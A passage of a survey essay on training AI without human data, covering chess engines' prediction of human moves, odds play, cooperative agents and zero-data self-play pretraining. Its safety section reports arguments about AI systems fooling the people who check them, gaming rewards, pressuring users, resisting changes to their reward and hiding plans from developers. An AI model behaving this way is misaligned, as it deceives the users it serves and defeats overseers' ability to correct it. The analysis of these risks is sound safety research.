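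| Kind of position | Share of people who play the best move | Share who play the most popular move |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious recapture | 95% | 95% |
| A quiet position with several good moves | 25% | 35% |
| A position with a tempting mistake | 30% | 55% |

If these three kinds of position are equally common, the engine matches 50 per cent of human moves without any information about people. The human model matches 62 per cent, and no predictor that sees only the position can do better, because people don't all play the same move in the same position. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even a single amateur may choose differently when a position comes up again. A ten-point gap between an engine and a human model is therefore much more significant than it would be if a perfect score were possible.

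McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results fit this explanation. All their models predicted good human moves better than bad ones. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the moves of 1900-rated players about 5 percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players, who make more mistakes. Maia predicted human moves better than Leela at almost every level of move quality, including blunders, so human errors must follow patterns that a network can learn from records of human games.

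Adding a search of only ten simulations lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search is good at finding the flaw in a tempting move, but a person who doesn't see the flaw plays the move anyway.

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested for some of these human tendencies. In games against Stockfish, Maia and Leela each recommended moves for the same side, and one of their recommendations was chosen at random. Where the two disagreed, Maia's recommendations showed most of the human biases the study examined, such as a preference for following rules taught in chess clubs. But Maia didn't avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people are supposed to overlook them. Leela recommended more moves on the flanks, meaning the three files at either edge of the board. Schut and colleagues mention that people who analysed AlphaZero's games noticed that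 it also favoured flank moves such as a4 and h4.

### Newer predictors

Leela has become much stronger since 2020 but no better at predicting people. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested the policy of BT4, a recent Leela network, on 11.3 million positions from the 2020 Maia benchmark, and the policy matched 43.1 per cent of the human moves. BT4 uses the Chessformer design, a transformer that treats each square as a separate unit. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Leela network of this design on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself.

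Siu and Istead also ran BT4 and several human-trained models on other collections of games:

| Model | Learned from | Online blitz games | Over-the-board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela BT4 | Self-play | 41.3% | 47.7% |
| Maia | Online human games | 50.4% | 48.6% |
| Maia-2 | Online human games | 52.3% | 49.6% |
| Allie | Online human games | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 55.0% | 55.1% |

BT4 trails Allie by 15 percentage points in predicting human moves in the blitz games. Monroe and colleagues report that their own model, Maia-3, does slightly better than the best version of Allie, with 57.1 per cent against 55.9 per cent on blitz positions that Allie's developers collected. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, plays much worse chess than Leela but predicts human moves about 14 points better. It learned from human text, which presumably included many game records. GPT-3.5 and the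 other human-trained models also have the advantage of using the players' ratings, while BT4's only input is the board.

In the over-the-board games, Maia and Maia-2 lead BT4 by only one or two points. These two networks learned from online games, mostly between amateurs, while tournament players tend to be stronger and have more time to think. A human model's advantage evidently shrinks when it has to predict players unlike those it learned from. The over-the-board test also includes opening moves, which the blitz test leaves out, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

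Siu and Istead's own system, UniMaia, starts with BT4 and keeps BT4's parameters fixed. A second branch, trained on human games, adjusts BT4's computations to fit a written description of the player. UniMaia reached 55.5 per cent on the blitz games after training on about 67 million moves, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. BT4 therefore seems to supply most of the chess knowledge that a model of human play needs, leaving relatively little to learn from human games. However, the second branch includes a language model, so UniMaia also draws on human text.

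UniMaia starts to play more strongly again when the description specifies a rating far below those in the human training games. Siu and Istead think BT4 is the likely cause, since its own choice of moves has more influence where there is little human data to override it.

Engines are more useful for predicting the moves of the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) gave a model Stockfish's scores for the 16 moves that Maia-3 rated most likely. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. On a more sensitive measure, which also counts the probability given to the human move, the improvement grew from 4 per cent for players rated 2800–2900 to 22 per cent for those above 3000. It was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it, as one would expect if elite players and engines share the ability to calculate.

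Carlson's result for the top group depends on only 105 players. He first had to remove many accounts, because 76 to 98 per cent of the unfiltered positions at this level came from declared engines or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A model trained on supposedly human top-rated games without this check could end up imitating other engines.

### Reading a player's skill

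A network that predicts human moves has good reason to estimate how strong the players are. Suppose that half of all players are weak and blunder in 30 per cent of difficult positions, while the other half blunder in 5 per cent. Without further information, the chance that a player will blunder in a difficult position is 17.5 per cent. If the player has already blundered in one, the odds that they are weak are six to one, and the chance of another blunder is

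$$\frac{6}{7}\times 0.30 + \frac{1}{7}\times 0.05 \approx 0.26$$

In self-play, the same engine plays both sides, so both have the same tendency to blunder. An earlier blunder gives no information about what kind of player made it, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping track of blunders.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found an estimate of player skill in a small language model trained only on the text of moves from human games. The model never received the players' ratings, but a linear probe on its activations classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations made the model win up to 2.6 times as often, so the model used its estimate of skill when choosing moves.

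Nobody appears to have published a skill probe for a self-play network. The closest evidence concerns what networks gain from being given earlier moves. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted human moves much better when given the previous seven positions, and that giving it 31 didn't help further. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that reached 55.2 per cent accuracy using the game's history and the players' clocks, compared with 47.6 per cent for a version given only the position. By contrast, the Leela network in the look-ahead experiments played well without the history.

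The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could run a Leela network that receives the game history as input on Lichess games, and fit a linear probe to its activations to predict each player's rating. They would have to test the probe on players left out of its training data, since it might otherwise identify individuals by their favourite openings.

A high probe score wouldn't be enough, because weak and strong players reach different positions. The probe could identify beginners from their undefended pieces, using the same activations the network needs to play chess. The controls from earlier probing studies, a probe on the network's input and another on an untrained network, would also help here. A probe on a network of the same design, trained on human games without ratings, would show how strong the signal is when training rewards it.

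Researchers could then push Leela's activations in the direction that the probe associates with weak players. If Leela has a model of human skill, its policy should start to favour the mistakes that people at that level make, which researchers could check against Maia's predictions. If the policy hardly changes, or shifts to errors that no human makes, the probe has found only a by-product of representing the position. This second outcome seems more likely, given how poorly Leela's early versions predict weak players' moves.

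### Giving odds

Strong chess players sometimes give a weaker opponent odds, which means starting without one of their pieces. An ordinary self-play engine has trouble playing under this handicap. AlphaZero's search models the opponent as a copy of the engine, and against such an opponent a game without a queen is lost from the start. Nearly every move then has a value close to −1, so the engine has little basis for choosing between them. A human master in the same position avoids exchanges, keeps the position complicated and plays moves that are hard to answer, even if a perfect opponent could refute them.

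Leela can still win many of these games. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that it performed at a rating of about 1800 without its queen, and about 2250 when its opponent also started without a knight. The average Lichess rating was 1525 in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's study, so Leela was too good for most people even without its queen, because it could win back so much material from their mistakes.

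Leela's developers made it better at giving odds by changing its opponent in training. Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that they further trained existing Leela networks on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players. In these games, Leela also used Contempt, a setting that makes it play as though its opponent were weaker. For the version that gives queen odds, they generated training data with the Maia network for 1900-rated players.

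The new network played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, scoring 83 per cent of the points. In three earlier matches against grandmasters at the same odds, the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10, scoring 33 per cent. The difference is large, but the engines and grandmasters were different, and Lenderman's match was unofficial. A match between the same grandmaster and Leela's original network would show more clearly how much the human-like training opponent contributed.

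There are still limits to how much material Leela can give away. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the version that starts without its knights has its own network and does almost as well against people as the one that gives a queen for a knight. But Kacper Drozdowski, an international master with a blitz rating above 2900, beat it convincingly in test games.

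The odds networks started from networks trained by self-play, but they also relied indirectly on human data, because their later opponents had learned from human games to imitate people. Through that last stage of training, the odds networks learned which risks succeed against people, which they couldn't learn from the earlier self-play.

KataGo trains for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, without using human data. In some of its training games, one copy searches more than the other, and the network receives the size of this advantage as an input. It can therefore learn how to play against a weaker opponent, and its developer can use the same input in games against people. However, the weaker opponent in training is a copy of KataGo that searches less, and its mistakes are no more likely to resemble a person's than those of Stockfish at a low depth. To imitate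 human play, KataGo has a separate network that learned from human games. Carlson explains that this network predicts the moves of players of a given strength and era, and that KataGo can combine it with its usual search.

### Cooperating with people

The lack of a human model costs a chess engine relatively little because its opponent's mistakes work in its favour. If $\pi^*$ is a perfect strategy and $u^*$ is the result of perfect play by both sides, then

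$$\min_{\pi'} u(\pi^*, \pi') = u^*$$

so no opponent $\pi'$, however strange, can hold the perfect player to a worse result. Real engines fall short of this guarantee, as KataGo's defeats showed, but it holds well enough for AlphaZero to beat people it knows nothing about.

In a cooperative game, a strategy that works perfectly in self-play can still work badly with a human partner. Suppose two cooks meet in a narrow kitchen and can pass if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. Two copies of an engine might learn always to step left. If the engine's partner is instead a person who steps right 80 per cent of the time, the pair will pass on only one attempt in five. The engine's training would not have revealed this problem, because it only ever played with copies of itself.

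*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by preparing and delivering soup. Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with human partners. Agents trained with a model of human players, fitted to records of people playing together, did better with people.

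The researchers attribute the failures to the self-play agents having worked only with expert copies of themselves, which leads them to expect any partner to follow the same efficient routine. If the partner does something else, the agent may wait for help that never comes or block the way. Agents that learn the board game Diplomacy from scratch have similar problems when they play with agents trained on human games.

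Training with varied artificial partners can also help an agent cooperate with people, without using human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained many *Overcooked* agents by self-play, using different random seeds, and kept several checkpoints of each, from untrained to fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of these partners. When playing with people, it scored higher than both an ordinary self-play agent and an agent trained with a model of human players. The human participants also preferred it as a partner.

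Partners from different seeds had different habits, and partners from different checkpoints had different levels of skill. They probably didn't play much like humans. If Leela's early versions are any guide, a half-trained agent fails in ways that people don't. But no single routine worked with all of them, so the new agent had to watch what its partner was doing and adjust.

In all these games, what an engine learns about other players depends on whom it trains with. Leela trains only against itself, and it predicts the moves of 1100-rated players no better than those of 1900-rated players. Maia learns the habits of one rating group, and Leela's odds networks learn what works against an imitator of strong players. The agent that trained with many partners learned something more general, which was enough for cooperation but would not let it predict people. In the narrow kitchen, for example,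 it could wait to see which way its partner steps without learning that most people step right.

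## Whether human-free training makes a system safer

Some AI safety researchers think a system would be safer if it knew nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant made this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They wanted more research on designs that don't model people. STEM AI, proposed in 2020, is one such design. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect it to make sure it isn't considering anything else.

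The argument for this kind of training depends on four claims:

- A system that trains without human data has no human model.
- A system with no human model is less able to manipulate people or get past their checks.
- It can still be capable enough to be worth building.
- People can still understand and check it.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue mainly for the claim about manipulation. They raise several difficulties with the rest and don't regard their case as decisive.

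### Learning about people without human data

Self-play chess engines seem to have no model of humans. Leela, for example, predicts beginners' moves no better than those of strong club players. But a chess engine's only input is the game, and most other tasks reveal more about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. A request to plan a city's transport contains far more information about people, because the passengers are people. STEM AI has the same problem, because a model trained on physics textbooks has trained on text that people wrote. Its training would be human-free only if a program generated the exercises and checked the answers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a virtual world built by an algorithm to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video.

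Close supervision can also teach a system about people. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, which the rules determine. But if supervisors rate how a system reasons, the system learns from their ratings what people find convincing. Developers could avoid this by rating only results, but they would lose a way to correct bad reasoning before it causes harm.

### Fooling the people who check

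Suppose that people ask an AGI to design a city's transit system and then judge its plans. Kumar and Garrabrant use this example to argue that a good-looking plan is better evidence of a good plan if the system that made it has no human model. Let $G$ mean that a plan is good and $L$ that it looks good to the people checking it. Then

$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

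Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 plans in 100 are good and that all 20 look good. If the system has no human model, perhaps 8 of the 80 bad plans look good by accident, so 20 of the 28 plans that pass the check are good, or 71 per cent. If the system has learned what people approve of, perhaps 60 of the bad plans look good, and the share falls to 20 in 80, or 25 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies only past exam papers, which makes the student's score a worse guide to how well they know the subject.

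This comparison assumes that both systems produce good plans equally often. But a system that understands passengers should design better transit for them. If 60 of its 100 plans were good and 30 of the 40 bad ones looked good, 90 plans would pass and 67 per cent of those would be good. It would be almost as reliable as the system with no human model and would produce three times as many good plans. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where knowing about people doesn't help much with the work.

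Avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who reject a bad plan will usually change the system and try again, which favours versions that happen to fool them. If each bad version has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure during training, which acts far more often.

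Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. If developers accidentally reversed the sign of an objective, a system aimed at human preferences might pursue whatever people most want to avoid, whereas the same error in a system that solves abstract puzzles would probably do less harm. A small change could also turn a system that predicts people's mistakes into one that exploits them. They add that a very detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

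A model of human behaviour makes manipulation easier, but a system can mislead people without one, as poker programs do when they bluff at a calculated frequency. The program that found KataGo's weakness by playing against it repeatedly is a more worrying example. A system that could practise on its supervisors in this way might learn which behaviour they fail to catch, even if it knew little about people at the start.

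A system that knows nothing about people can still harm them. More computing power and materials help with almost any hard scientific problem, so a very capable STEM AI might try to acquire them in ways that harm people. It could also build another model to help with its work, and that model might not stay within the same limits.

### Whether such a system would be useful

AlphaZero and the Stratego program Ataraxos show that human-free training can produce superhuman play. It is much less clear that the same approach would work for tasks without a definite winner.

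Kumar and Garrabrant ask how people would use a system that could prove theorems or build materials atom by atom but knew nothing about human values. Someone would have to turn each human problem into a precise task that makes no reference to people, and precise descriptions tend to leave out things people care about. A route planner that optimises only cost and travel time might run a railway through a cemetery because the land is flat and empty. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs, as it was for Leela's odds networks, which improved by training against an imitator of human players.

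STEM AI avoids part of this difficulty because it is limited to work whose benefits don't depend on understanding people. The standard example is predicting how proteins fold, which could help cure diseases. But a STEM AI could not help researchers make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might also speed up the development of powerful technology, including more dangerous AI.

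### Understanding and checking the system

AlphaZero's network contains many concepts that people recognise, which suggests that researchers could understand at least part of a system trained without human data. But researchers couldn't explain most of the patterns in its later layers, and experts used KataGo for years without noticing that it misjudges ring-shaped groups.

Human-free training might make one kind of check easier, because any sign of information about people is a warning in a system that is supposed to contain none. In a system that models people legitimately, researchers would have to distinguish predicting what a user needs from predicting what the user will fall for, and the two might look very similar in the activations. Searching for any model of people is simpler, although a probe that finds nothing can't prove that no such model exists.

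Other checks would become harder. A language model trained on human text can describe its plans in words, though not always reliably. AlphaZero outputs only moves, probabilities and values, so Schut and colleagues had to search its activations to find ideas that people could learn. A scientific system with the same limitation might produce a correct reactor design that no engineer could check before construction.

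### What board games leave out

Board games differ from most of the world in ways that affect all four claims:

| | Board game | World that contains people |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed and written down | Changing, and often unwritten |
| Simulator | Perfect, so training can include millions of games | Approximate, and some real mistakes are permanent |
| Reward | Exact, because the rules determine who won | A measurement that stands in for what someone wants |
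| People | None, since the opponent is a copy of the engine | Part of what the system observes and affects |

AlphaZero can practise without human data because it has a perfect simulator of its game. Nobody can write a simulator of human society from the rules of physics, so an agent that has to act in society must learn about it from records or experience, and either way it learns about people. An agent trained only in a simulated world without people would avoid this, but it would be unprepared to act in human society.

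An exact reward helps too, although it doesn't guarantee the behaviour developers intended. The first attack on KataGo won only through a technicality in the scoring rules. Unexpected behaviour like this is harmless in a game, but a delivery robot could injure someone the first time it does something unexpected.

### The Era of Experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In April 2025 they published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the paper calls for a shift from training on human knowledge to agents that learn from their own experience. These agents would keep learning for months or years and use world models, which are internal simulations that predict the consequences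 of their actions.

Silver and Sutton propose to base the rewards on measurements of the world, such as costs, exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. A user who wanted to get fitter might have an agent whose reward combined heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and a neural network would use these reports to adjust the reward. If $s_{i,t}$ is measurement $i$ at time $t$ and $w_i$ is its weight, a simple version would be

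$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \sum_i w_i\, s_{i,t}\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w\; F(\pi_w)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the behaviour that earns the most reward with weights $w$, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with that behaviour. Silver and Sutton expect that this could let a small amount of human data direct a large amount of independent learning.

Training on satisfaction reports, heart rates or exam results is not human-free, because satisfaction reports are human judgements and the other two record how a particular person responded. An agent rewarded for someone's Spanish results over several years would have an incentive to learn when that person gets bored, what embarrasses them and how they respond to pressure. It could develop a detailed model of that person even if it started with no model of humans.

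Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but thinks this reward scheme would be disastrous. Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, first objects that an agent can earn a high reward without doing what the user wanted. An agent rewarded for the user's exercise could earn points by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's Spanish could earn them by bribing the examiner, and perhaps by acquiring enough money to hire every good tutor.

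Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because an agent could also pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the weights doesn't help either, in Byrnes's view. If every combination of the available measurements rewards some dangerous behaviour, then any combination a system chooses will do so too.

Another problem is that an agent plans with a learned estimate of future reward, much as AlphaZero's search relies on its value output, and this estimate can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. Avoiding the drug is good for them, but it shows that a learner's plans can go against its reward signal. An agent might similarly try to prevent its developers from changing its reward.

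Developers can correct such faults today by stopping an agent, changing its reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. In a later post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he also doubts that using AI to help supervise such agents would do much good.

### Knowing people without sharing their norms

Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what a system could do with knowledge of people, while Byrnes worries more about what it would lack without human training data. A language model learns to continue human text, so it also picks up human habits, including politeness and a reluctance to harm others. Byrnes considered the friendly behaviour of early 2025 language models some evidence that they weren't secretly hostile, though he noted more bad behaviour as developers added reinforcement learning.

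An agent that learns only from rewards doesn't inherit these habits. It can observe people without imitating them. Byrnes gives the example of a man queuing for ice cream. A person who sees him learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and usually also feels that joining the queue is the right thing to do. An agent without social motives would learn only the fact about ice cream, and would push in whenever that worked better.

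If Byrnes is right, agents that learn by acting among people could have the disadvantages of both kinds of training. They would learn from experience how people behave, knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant consider dangerous, but would not absorb human norms. A board game engine has neither the knowledge nor the norms, so its results can't show how an agent with only the knowledge would behave.

Byrnes is nearly certain that such an agent would only be pretending to be kind, unless someone invents a better way to set its rewards. That is a very strong prediction to base on an argument about algorithms and a few examples from simple environments. One commenter on his post suspects that developers will have to stop agents from cheating on their rewards before they can make those agents extremely capable. Byrnes accepts that ordinary debugging will keep fixing visible cheating, but not that it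 would catch an agent that can hide its plans. He thinks a solution probably exists, since people are capable and mostly kind.

Silver discussed these risks on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes, using the example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. He suggests that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice that people were becoming distressed and change course, but he doesn't claim to have the answers and says an enormous amount of research remains. Byrnes also credits him with saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

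Silver's suggestion needs a system that recognises human distress, while Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer one that knows nothing about it. These approaches to AI safety are incompatible, although both start with less human data. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise the choice and conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this kind of learning. The Decoder reports that the company was registered in November 2025 and that Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. He considers language models fundamentally limited because they depend on what people already know. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he told *WIRED* that human data is like a fossil fuel and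 learning from experience is like renewable energy.

The company has raised an unusual amount of money for its age. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)* puts its funding at $1.1 billion and its valuation at $5.1 billion, with Nvidia, Google and the British government's AI fund among the investors. While the deal was still being negotiated, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* described it as potentially the largest first funding round ever for a European start-up. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026).

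On 7 September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* that the company had hired six people from Google DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and the investment firm Flying Fish. Kahn says it plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six was there at the start.

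Silver's aims go well beyond games, however. He told *WIRED* that a superintelligence should discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics by itself. A system might discover new mathematics without knowing anything about people, but it could hardly design a workable form of government that way. Unless the company kept to subjects such as mathematics, its success would therefore do little to support the case for AI that knows nothing about people.

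### Self-play that produces its own training data

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a general-purpose counterpart of AlphaZero. Its two networks begin with random parameters, whereas Absolute Zero began with a language model already trained on human text. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs. The other, the learner, predicts each byte (a number from 0 to 255) of the programs' output from the bytes before it.

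The programs are written in a tiny language with eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations. In principle the language can express any computation. Every sequence of instructions runs without an error, so even a generator with no prior knowledge produces usable data. A program can also read random numbers, which lets it produce many different outputs.

At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and there is nothing to learn from them. They settled on a reward for output that continues what the learner has recently been learning:

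$$r_i = \Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e) \big\rangle\Big|$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of program $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's prediction loss on it, and $\theta_e$ are the learner's parameters in round $e$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The difference $\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e$ shows how the parameters have changed since round $\lfloor e/2 \rfloor$, and $P_e$ rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does.

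Suppose the learner has only two parameters, the rescaling has no effect, and the difference is (2, 0). A program with gradient (0.5, 0.1) earns a reward of 1.0. A program the learner has already mastered might have a gradient of (0.01, 0) and earn 0.02. Noise might have a gradient of (0, 0.8), which is large but unrelated to the learner's progress, so it earns 0.

In each round, the learner trains on the outputs of new programs, altered versions of successful ones, and programs from earlier rounds. The generator shifts towards programs with high rewards. Another term in its objective keeps its choice of instructions close to random, which favours short programs. By round 512, the generator had produced programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. Random sampling produced none of these in the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

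Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics, without training it on any of them. As the amount of computation $C$ increased, the prediction loss fell along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is a floor that more computation doesn't lower, and a larger exponent $b$ means faster progress towards it. An exponent of 0.123, the value for web text, means that ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining loss above the floor.

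| Data | Exponent with self-play | Published exponents for training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponents measure how quickly predictions improve, not how accurate they are. In a comparison of reward schemes, learners with a million parameters that had trained by self-play needed 5.34 bits per byte to predict web text. Those trained on random programs needed 7.75, and guessing every byte with equal probability needs 8. Both groups did worse than a fixed table of how often each character occurs in English, which would need only about 4.5. The larger models do better, but they have under 25 million parameters, which is still tiny by current standards.

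Much of the improvement comes from choosing which programs to train on, since random programs from the same language led to much slower progress. Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with training on human-designed artificial grammars. Self-play worked better for images, music and speech, while the grammars did for text and code.

They explain these results by dividing what data can teach into two kinds of information. Universal structure, such as repetition or nesting, occurs in many kinds of data. Contingent information is specific to one world, such as the spelling of a word or the date of a battle. Their formula for the loss is

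$$L = E + k_1 N^{-\alpha} + k_2 I^{-\beta} + k_3 S^{-\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $I$ the amount of contingent information, $S$ the amount of universal structure, and the other letters are constants. Self-play increases only $S$, so the term with $I$ doesn't shrink. The formula fits the results, but the researchers didn't measure the two kinds of information separately.

The training counts as human-free by the test used for game engines, although people influenced it slightly. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the learner's predictions on web text and DNA. They also tried several rewards at a small scale before choosing one. Neither step trained the networks on human data, and a few settings can carry very little information about how people behave.

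These results at first seem to support the claim that a system trained without human data has no model of humans. The learner gets better at predicting human text without learning anything specific to people. It learns patterns that text shares with music and DNA, much as AlphaZero matches many human moves just by finding good ones. Cowsik and colleagues say this training can't supply contingent information, which includes typical human errors, habits and levels of skill.

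The learner can pick up new patterns from its input without further training. Given pairs of numbers followed by their sums, it guessed and copied at first, but added correctly after about eight examples. It learned to reverse strings and look up entries in a list in the same way. AlphaZero can't learn a new task from examples like this.

A much more capable learner of this kind could finish training with no model of people and then build one from the first messages it read. The present learner can take in only 4,096 bytes at a time, about two pages of text, and nobody has tested whether it can infer anything about the person who wrote them. Cowsik and colleagues also suggest using self-play to prepare a model for ordinary training. A model prepared this way needed 320 million units of audio data to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. If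 the ordinary training used human text, the model would learn about people from that text. To keep a general learner ignorant of people, developers would have to control both its training data and everything it reads afterward.
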